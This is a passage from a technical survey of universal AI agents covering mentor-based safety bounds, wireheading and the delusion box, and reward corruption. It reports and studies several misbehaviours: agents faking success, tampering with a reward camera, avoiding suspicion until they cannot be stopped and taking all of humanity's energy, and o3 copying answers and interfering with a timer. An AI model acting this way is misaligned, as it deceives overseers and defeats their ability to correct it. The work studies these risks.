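which is about 69,000 over an infinite lifetime if L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 1/1000.

### How well the handcuffed agent performs

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent has sublinear regret against its best mentor, of order T^(2/3 + ε) after T cycles for any ε > 0. The bound applies to the expected number of cycles in which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's, excluding mentors that the agent almost never picks. T^(2/3) is 1% of T when T is a million and 0.1% when T is a billion.

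Ebtekar and Cohen also give an explicit bound on the expected sum of squared shortfalls, which can be enormous because it grows with the square of L. With a single mentor and the numbers above, this bound is weaker than the trivial bound of 1 per cycle until about 4 × 10²² cycles have passed. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

This regret compares the agent with a mentor who would take over from the agent's current history. If the agent has already fallen into a trap, the mentor starts in the same trap. Guaranteeing that the agent avoids traps therefore requires a separate safety result.

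### Simple events without precedent

Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E, the Bayes-optimal policy never causes E before a mentor does.

For example, suppose the agent runs a waterworks, and E is setting the chlorine dose above 10 milligrams per litre. If nobody has ever done this, the agent's experience cannot rule out an environment that behaves normally until someone does, then gives −L forever. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to this outcome if it sets the dose that high. The value of the action is then at most

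(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 or less if p is at least 2/(L + 1). If some other action is worth more than −1, the agent prefers it. Otherwise a mentor takes over. An event with a shorter description has a larger p. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L must be about a billion, and each further bit doubles the L required.

The designers don't need to foresee E or write it down, and the same argument covers simple new ways of tampering with the reward signal. But for any L, the guarantee covers only events with short enough descriptions. It also weakens each time E occurs. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, only mentors can cause the first 36 occurrences, but the agent may cause later ones itself.

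The safety result uses only the weights in the universal prior, so it holds even if the agent's class does not contain the true environment. The regret bound fails in that case because its ln(1/w(μ)) term becomes infinite.

The result does not protect against unsafe mentors. Once a mentor has set the chlorine too high, the agent may do the same. Ebtekar and Cohen add that each mentor must deal with the consequences of other policies' actions, so a mentor that would be safe if it acted from the start may not be safe when it takes over midway.

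They also acknowledge that the agent is uncomputable and that it avoids harmless as well as harmful novelty. It may therefore be unable to achieve things that its mentors cannot. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

In Markov decision processes, an agent that returns to a state can use what a mentor did there before. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* presents the first regret bound for an agent that asks for help to avoid traps. The bound covers a finite number of possible processes, each with finitely many states. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor do so. This doesn't help if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

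*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states by assuming that advice carries over between similar ones. Each state is a list of n numbers. If the agent is in one state but takes the mentor's action for another, the probabilities of the next state can differ from those under the mentor's action for the current state by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two states. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

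In each cycle, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor has already recommended that action in a state within distance T^(−1/(n + 1)) of the current one, where T is the total number of cycles. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the recommendation. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of cycles and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. For a million cycles, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10, so an agent with n = 10 may need help in a large share of its cycles.

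Unlike Ebtekar and Cohen, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and then acts on its own, so the agent's regret keeps growing if it enters a trap the mentor avoids. To bound this regret, they show that the total extra risk of a disastrous mistake goes to zero as T grows. With n = 1, this risk is of order T^(−1/4). Since a mistake causes a loss of at most T, the expected loss is of order T^(3/4).

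The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but the mentor's policy must belong to a known and fairly simple class. The agent must also see the full state and measure distances accurately. Without the similarity assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, advice about a 2.9 mm spot could be badly wrong for a 3.1 mm one, unless the description of the state put the two far apart. The mentor can be imperfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor makes irreversible mistakes, the agent may too.

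### Abstaining without a mentor

Sometimes an agent has no mentor but can safely do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that receives an input in each cycle and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The expected reward of committing is positive for one completely familiar input and changes by at most c per unit of distance between inputs. The inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

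Liaw and Plaut first show why the agent needs to be cautious. Suppose committing earns 1 − cd at distance d from the familiar input, and the inputs' average distance from it is infinite. Then any agent that always commits in the first cycle has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms that start by trying every arm make this mistake.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose every input is at distance T, where T is the number of cycles, and committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − cT every time. An agent that commits even once may lose cT − 1, while an agent that never commits may miss a total reward of T. Either way, the possible regret grows in proportion to T.

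Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm abstains from nearly all inputs at a distance of more than ln T, about 14 when T is a million cycles. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful. For inputs described by n numbers, the expected regret is of order T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)), ignoring logarithms, plus T times the probability that an input lies beyond the limit. For any fixed distribution, that probability goes to zero as T grows, so the regret is sublinear.

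If nearby inputs can have very different rewards, one commitment inside the trusted region could be disastrous. The algorithm also requires abstaining to be safe, which it may not be for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. The model contains no inescapable traps. A large loss does not change later inputs or rewards, so its effect on the average reward becomes negligible over a long enough lifetime.

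## When the agent can influence its own reward

Legg and Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that one agent can serve many purposes because reward reaches it as part of the percept. But such an agent values anything that raises the reward signal, whether or not the designers wanted it. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt can earn that reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the camera. Researchers call this kind of interference wireheading, after experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever that stimulated their own brains.

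### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied agents that can rewrite their own percepts. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which applies the program to the environment's output and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves the output unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what four versions of AIXI with different aims would do once the agents had learned enough about the box.

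The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. The agent's expected average reward is at least p if it uses the box and at most pr + (1 − p) if it doesn't, since it can earn at most 1 per cycle in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values of p. For r = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

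The goal-seeking agent receives utility only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each cycle of delay halves that utility. Suppose the goal takes ten cycles of real work, but a sequence of three false observations would also count as success. If the agent assigns probability p to being able to produce that sequence, faking success is worth at least p/8 and the real work is worth 1/1024, so the agent fakes success if p exceeds 1/128.

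The prediction-seeking agent receives utility for each percept it predicts correctly. Because it sometimes mispredicts the real environment, it sets the box to output something easy to predict, such as endless 0s.

The knowledge-seeking agent, which values information instead of reward, tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box from a sequence it has programmed into the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this is the only agent that will not use the box consistently. Leike notes that random noise can still distract it.

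Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but Bill Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that they are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to discover the box, which a Bayes-optimal agent may never do.

The reward-seeking agent needs to replace only its reward, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations too. This advantage matters in Ring and Orseau's second model, where the environment can also alter the agent's program. In the simplest case, the agent either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives a reward of 0. An intact reward-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 from the box in every cycle, so it maximises reward by staying intact. The prediction-seeking agent also has to stay intact, but to watch for danger it has to see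 percepts that it may fail to predict.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, an agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to clean a floor or cure a disease. Hibbard therefore looked for a remedy that would work for agents whose goals people choose.

### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover for itself that it can control its reward. They argue that this would probably be fatal for humanity. Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, summarises the argument using an example in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world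 is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of the hypotheses' weights. The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, it tries to control what the camera records.

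The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen assesses each in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts at each game to work out what earns reward.

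Next, the agent must plan rationally under uncertainty and understand what information is worth. For example, suppose it earns 0.6 per cycle by honest work, and that testing the camera costs one cycle's reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can earn 1 in every cycle after the test. With γ = 0.99 and a probability q for the camera hypothesis, testing is worth

0.99 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.6] = 0.594 + 0.396q,

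which exceeds 0.6 when q is above about 1.5%. Cohen accepts that an agent need not plan this way, and cites his own pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

The third assumption is that the agent's prior does not strongly favour the box over the camera. Under a universal prior, a hypothesis whose program is six bits longer has about 1/64 of the weight, which is just enough to make the test worthwhile in this example. Cohen agrees that the assumption probably fails for an agent that has only played chess. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis that describes the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result of the game. But an agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

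To widen the gap, Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings do not count. Cohen replied that the agent would then consider the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees except when someone sends the "does not count" signal. This hypothesis also fits the new data, but it is longer than the earlier one. The method might therefore help if designers could make the hypothesis long enough, and Cohen would like others to investigate this.

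The argument also requires that the agent lose little reward by running the test. Cohen thinks an ingenious agent could usually find such a test, but the lost reward matters more to an agent that cares only about the near future. In the example, lowering γ to 0.9 raises the threshold for q from 1.5% to about 17%. Cohen therefore regards short horizons as a possible safeguard, though he expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

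A fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Here, the achievement is lasting control of the reward. The assumption may fail for an agent Cohen designed, which works with a human operator in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the episode ends. Any threat to the seal ends the episode, which gives a theoretical argument against the agent gaining lasting control. That argument doesn't apply to an agent connected to the internet.

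Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent must be able to beat a less capable one in any winnable contest. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne apply this to a contest with humanity for energy. After the test, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 forever. If the chance of this is already 99.9999%, the agent could use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people, raising the chance to 99.99999%. The gain is tiny, but nothing else has any value to the agent. It would therefore want all the usable energy on Earth, leaving none for humans.

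Switching the agent off might not help. Cohen argues that it would avoid suspicion until people could no longer stop it, and might first start a second agent to protect the reward channel. He describes his estimates as deliberately optimistic, but they still give at least a 39% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. That figure also depends on his guesses about laws and developers' choices, which the theory does not address.

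### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, rejects the premise of such arguments in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). AIXI maximises reward by definition, but most trained systems are not defined that way. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts away trash, this strengthens the computations for recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but its training has not given it the goal of getting the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so could change it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

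One objection is that training selects for systems that get high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it, such as putting trash away. The essay mainly concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. Turner concedes that AIXI would kill its makers and seize its reward, but sees no evidence that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

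Cohen objects that an agent cannot do well in many unfamiliar tasks unless it works out where reward comes from and deliberately pursues it. He also argues that humans are not a counterexample, because they are born with some of their desires instead of learning them all from reward. Model-free training does not settle whether an agent will pursue reward, since it can produce a network that plans internally. In a 2025 addition to the essay, Turner acknowledges having overlooked that language models learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

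Some trained systems tamper with their scores. In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a fast program, had copied the right answer from the scoring software and interfered with the timing. The theory predicts this kind of behaviour, but the behaviour does not show that o3 was aiming at reward. Turner's definition concerns systems that would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward, and o3 did not face that choice. Turner considered admitting that such behaviour had refuted part of the original claim, but decided that the claim had never been about exploiting badly specified tasks.

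The dispute makes no difference for an agent that does plan to maximise a reward signal. The remaining proposals change what such an agent maximises or what evidence it receives.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between true and observed reward. In its corrupted-reward decision process, each state of a Markov decision process has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The agent should maximise the true reward, which it cannot observe directly.

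Their "no free lunch" theorem states that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, suppose an agent chooses in each cycle between two rooms that both always show a reward of 1. In one possible world, the left room's true reward is 1 and the right room's is 0. In another, these are reversed. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share x of its time in the left room, it loses 1 − x per cycle in the first world and x in the second. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least 1/2 per cycle, which is half the worst policy's loss of 1.

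Learning therefore requires some limit on corruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues show that richer feedback can solve this problem. Suppose the agent can also receive reports about one state while in another, as when a person in one room describes what another room is worth. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent receives reports about a given state from more than 2q states, most of the reports are correct. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough. The agent can then learn the true rewards and achieve sublinear regret, provided that the number of states is finite and the agent can keep moving between them.

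Without such reports, the agent can reduce the damage by choosing at random among states with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. Suppose at most one of 100 states is corrupt, and at least ten have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. If the agent picks one of these at random and can stay there, it has at most a 1/10 chance of having picked the corrupt state, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per cycle. An agent that always picks the highest observed reward may choose the corrupt state and get a true reward of 0.

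The limit on corruption is a strong assumption. Cohen argues that every kind of feedback reaches the agent through a physical process, and that an agent that must learn how the world works will consider controlling that process. If it took over the computer that receives all the reports, every report could be wrong at once, and a majority vote would not help.

### Reward as evidence about what people want

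In value learning, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, the agent maximises an unknown utility function and treats its percepts as evidence about that function. The value of an action a is

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(u | h) u(h),

where the first sum covers future histories h and the second covers possible utility functions u. In the camera example, the utility could be the number on the box. An agent that knows this, and knows that paper blocks the view, gains nothing by showing the camera a 1.

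Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to prevent wireheading without listing the actions that count as wireheading. The agent predicts its reward in two ways, from its model of the world and from its beliefs about utility, and may take only actions for which the predictions agree. Its model of the world predicts that covering the camera with a 1 will give a reward of 1. If its beliefs about the box predict 0.6, the rule forbids the action. This works only if the model is good enough to reveal the disagreement.

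A badly designed value learner can manipulate what it learns. Suppose an owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The agent makes good tea, worth 1 if the owner wants tea, and poor coffee, worth 0.5 if the owner wants coffee. The wrong drink is worth 0. If the agent asks a neutral question, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A learner that treats every answer as true would expect 1 from a leading question that the owner always answers with "tea", so it would ask that question instead. A Bayesian learner that accounts for the leading question's effect would learn nothing from the answer and expect only 0.5 from making tea, so it would ask the neutral question.

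*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent cannot manipulate it at all, as when learning amounts to Bayesian updating about a fact that the agent's actions cannot change. Unriggability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average. In one of the paper's examples of rigging, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and gets reward when the user enters the correct one, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

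Value learning requires the designers to specify a prior over utility functions and a rule for how percepts depend on the true one. If the rule is fixed and correct, the agent cannot expect to push its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy, because the average posterior always equals the prior. But if the agent has to learn the rule from its percepts, it may face the same ambiguity as before, because the data fit both a utility that depends on the box and one that depends on the camera.

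### Leaving the utility function alone

An agent that could edit its own program might replace its utility function with one that is always satisfied. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates its future. For example, an agent that values planting trees might expect a utility of 0.6 per cycle from planting them. It could change its utility function to one that gives 1 whatever happens, but it would then stop planting trees.

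A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it expects a utility of 1 and makes the change. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and accounts for how the change would alter its later actions. It expects that no trees would be planted after the change, which gives a utility of 0, so it leaves its utility function alone. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current utility function, but wrongly assumes it will keep planting trees after the change. It expects a utility of 0.6 either way, so it might make the change by accident.

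Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that are at least as good by its current utility function. The result assumes that the agent plans optimally and correctly predicts how a modification would affect its behaviour, and that the modification has no direct effect on the environment or on utility. Without this last assumption, the agent might accept a modification it would otherwise reject, for example if someone offered to plant a million trees in exchange.

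This result does not prevent wireheading. An agent whose utility is the reward in its percepts can still cover the camera without changing its utility function. Agents that apply a fixed reward function to their observations have the same problem, since they can tamper with the observations. Cohen notes that a proposed solution works only if the agent already knows its environment, which would require the designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

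Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts. A cleaning robot with this utility function would value a clean floor, and it would predict from its model that covering the camera leaves the floor dirty. The agent needs an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die while drying their hair. Even if the model is accurate, the designers have to identify which part of it represents a clean floor, which may be hard if the agent learned the model on its own.

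*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites the 2022 argument as a reason to extend AIXI beyond reward, so that designers can choose the utility function it maximises.

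## Utilities over histories and the chance that interaction ends

Designers can choose AIXI's goal directly by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function u that assigns a number to every complete history. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected u in its mixture, and its percepts need not contain rewards. A discounted sum of rewards is one such function, so the reward-based agent is a special case. But Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that specifying u is strictly harder than giving rewards, because designers have to know the whole function before the agent starts.

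A utility function over histories still depends only on the agent's actions and percepts, so the agent still has an incentive to tamper with its input, as *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) warns.

### When rewards are enough

Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right button. Its designers want it to press different buttons in the two rooms, but don't mind which button it presses in which room. A reward that depends only on the current room and button (a Markov reward) can't express this goal. If "left in the first room, right in the second" and the reverse are both optimal, then either button is optimal in either room, so pressing left in both is optimal too. A utility over histories can express the goal by assigning 1 if the first two presses differ and 0 otherwise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be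 expressed by any Markov reward, and provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable one whenever one exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences such rewards can represent. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms give each history h a utility u(h), and one could define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u. But that reward may depend on the entire history. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, a fifth axiom is necessary. Let t·h be the history that begins with step t and continues with h. For each t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of any two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). Preferences satisfy all five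 axioms if and only if there is a reward function r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0. This is a discounted sum of rewards, and the discounting is geometric if γ(t) is the same for every step.

The fifth axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference about what follows, but not to reverse it. The two-room goal violates this axiom because the designers prefer that the agent go left after going right, and right after going left.

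Bowling and colleagues allow environments that depend on the whole history, but their rewards and discount factors must depend only on the latest step. The general theory has no such restriction and permits, for example, the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), which make an agent's horizon grow with age. With these weights, an extra step at the start multiplies the importance of the next reward by 1/3 and that of the one after it by 1/2, so no single discount factor γ(t) can produce both changes. Bowling and colleagues also assume that the environment always returns another observation, so their theorem does not cover interactions that might end.

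In the theorem, multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to each reward may change preferences, because an extra 1 per step favours long histories over short ones.

### Bounded and continuous utilities

Suppose each percept can be any whole number, and utility is the first number the agent sees. A program that displays 10^1000 might be only 60 bits long. Its weight would be about 10^(−18), so it would add about 10^982 to the expected utility. Other short programs display far larger numbers, and the sum has no finite limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that this happens for every computable, unbounded utility function on percepts. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to choose between policies. The simplest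 remedy is a bounded utility function.

Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a continuous function is also bounded, and an optimal policy exists. Discounted rewards meet the condition because late rewards carry little weight. In the earlier example, where the agent can always gain by cashing in one cycle later, the utility is not continuous and no optimal policy exists.

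### Missing probability as death

Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing percepts, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. To calculate expected utility, the agent needs some way to value the missing probability.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy chooses each action after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that each policy's value stays the same if the missing probability is instead assigned to an extra percept that has reward 0 and repeats forever. The agent therefore treats death as a reward of 0, although its designers never specified a reward for death.

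Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights add up to 1. Always choosing action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses action 2 has probability 2^(−t) of receiving the reward in cycle t, so this policy is worth

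2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent should choose action 1.

In an environment that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c to the value of every policy, so it changes no decision. In the perilous environment, the agent collects c only while the interaction lasts. The values of actions 1 and 2 become 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, so action 2 is better if c is below −1/2. For example, subtracting 0.6 leaves both rewards positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but the values become 0.4 and about 0.47, so the agent switches to action 2.

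Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. For example, an agent that receives −0.01 in every cycle and has an off switch will use it, because carrying on is worth −0.01 and switching off is worth 0. Designers can avoid this dependence on the reward scale by adding a death percept and choosing its reward.

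Martin and colleagues also suggest that the effect might be used to stop an agent from improving itself to a dangerous level, since an agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself once it was capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a hard design problem.

### What survival teaches the agent

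An agent that doesn't know its environment can wrongly infer from its survival that the environment is safe. Suppose it gives weight 0.6 to the perilous environment and 0.4 to a safe copy in which action 2 always pays 2. Always choosing action 2 is worth 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 1 for action 1, so the agent chooses action 2. Each time it survives, the odds of the perilous environment halve. After ten survivals, the weight of that environment is about 0.15%. But if the environment is perilous, action 2 is still as likely to end the interaction as it was the first time.

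Martin and colleagues prove in general that the weight of a risky environment, relative to a copy with the risk removed, never rises while the agent survives, and falls each time the agent survives a real risk. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Under the universal prior, the agent's estimated chance of dying from the actions it actually takes goes to zero.

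This convergence is on-policy, meaning that it applies only to the actions the agent actually takes. If an agent believes that jumping off a cliff would kill it and never jumps, its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is dangerous, so it keeps its belief. It becomes sure that it will live forever if it keeps acting as it does, but not that it would survive every possible action.

### Missing probability as ignorance

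Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of death, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. For Solomonoff's prior, the lower bound on the missing share is higher at steps with short descriptions, such as 1,024, but a robot is no more likely to break down at those steps. A robot's destruction might not end its history either, since a model of the world could predict blank percepts from then on.

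They propose treating the missing probability as a gap in the agent's predictions. The agent then has a credal set, a set of probability distributions compatible with what it knows. For a semimeasure ν, the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability that ν gives it. In the toy example of the universal prior, after the data 00, the next symbol was 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 0, which left 1/6 missing. Any share of that 1/6 could go to either symbol, so the credal set contains every distribution in which the probability of 0 is between 5/6 and 1.

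The Choquet integral generalises expected value to such cases. For a utility that is never negative, it adds up, over every level b from zero upwards, the probability that ν guarantees to outcomes with utility at least b. Suppose the symbol 0 has utility 3 and the symbol 1 has utility 1. A utility of at least 1 is certain, and anything between 1 and 3 has a guaranteed probability of 5/6, so the integral is

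1 × 1 + 2 × 5/6 = 8/3.

This is also the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the credal set, which comes from giving all the missing probability to the symbol 1. The two calculations always agree for bounded utilities and the semimeasures that Wyeth and Hutter use. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore plans for the worst distribution in its credal set.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation of a history gives rewards of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the standard value function, so the death and ignorance interpretations lead to the same decisions.

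### Where death and ignorance lead to different choices

In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. If the interaction might end, the ignorant agent assumes a reward of 1 in every later cycle instead of 0. Let V be the value of always choosing action 2. Half of the probability goes to a reward of 2 followed by the same situation again, and the other half goes to rewards of 1 forever, so

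V = 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × V) + 1/2 × 1,

which gives V = 4/3. The agent now prefers action 2. The table shows what happens when the designers shift both rewards by the same amount.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death: always 1 | Death: always 2 | Ignorance: always 1 | Ignorance: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

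Under ignorance, adding a constant to the utilities changes all values by the same amount, because every distribution in the credal set sums to 1. Negative rewards therefore do not make the agent try to end the interaction. If rewards can be anything from −1 to 0, the agent with the off switch values switching off at −1, so it prefers to continue at −0.01.

However, the ignorant agent is sensitive to rewards that never occur. If the designers add 0 to the list of possible rewards in the original perilous environment, the value of always choosing action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent goes back to action 1.

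Under the death interpretation, designers can also give a finished history any utility they like. For example, if designers want an agent to send a message in cycle 1 and then stop, they could assign utility 1 to the history that ends there and 0.5 to every history that continues. No Choquet integral can represent this preference, because it values an ended history no higher than its worst continuation, which is 0.5. The utility function must still be continuous, so if living forever has no penalty, the penalty for dying must shrink the later death comes. A constant penalty of 1 would violate continuity, because a history that ends very late is identical to an endless one until the death.

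The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can approximate the optimal Choquet value from below if the utility function is continuous, never negative, and can itself be approximated from below. This can fail under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. As the program runs, it finds more of the probability of each history. The death interpretation assigns utility 0 to probability not yet found, so the estimate falls when some of that probability turns out to belong to a history with negative utility. The Choquet integral assigns it the worst possible utility, so the estimate can only rise. By itself, this does not improve the best known result on approximating AIXI.

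### Other ways to handle the gap

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst. An agent could instead rescale the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, this removes the danger and gives always choosing action 2 a value of 2. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the link with the Choquet integral as one piece of evidence that pessimism may be natural under ignorance, but says its implications for rationality need further study.

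*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) bounds the errors of agents that plan with an approximate mixture, but assumes that probabilities add up to 1. Extending the bounds to semimeasures would require choosing between the death and ignorance interpretations.

A different prior could make the choice unnecessary, because an AIXI built on a mixture of only proper probability distributions would never have to value a history that stops. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026) constructs such a mixture. The algorithm checks each program's probabilities in stages. If they are inconsistent or the program stalls, the algorithm keeps the constraints gathered so far and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. Programs that already compute a proper distribution are unaffected. A stalled program may later resume, so the algorithm sometimes has to revise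 its answers. The mixture is therefore only limit-computable, like the predictions of Solomonoff's prior. Solomonoff's prior has a lower log loss than the new mixture on some infinite sequences.

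## Environments that contain other agents or the agent itself

The convergence results for Bayesian agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is called the grain of truth condition. This condition is hard to meet when the environment contains other learning agents, because what each agent does depends on what the others believe. It is also hard to meet when the agent is part of the world it predicts.

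### Players who learn about each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move, but does not know the others' policies. It starts with a prior over those policies, updates it after every round and plays the Bayes-optimal policy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives positive weight to the policies the others actually use, then for any ε > 0, play from some round onwards closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

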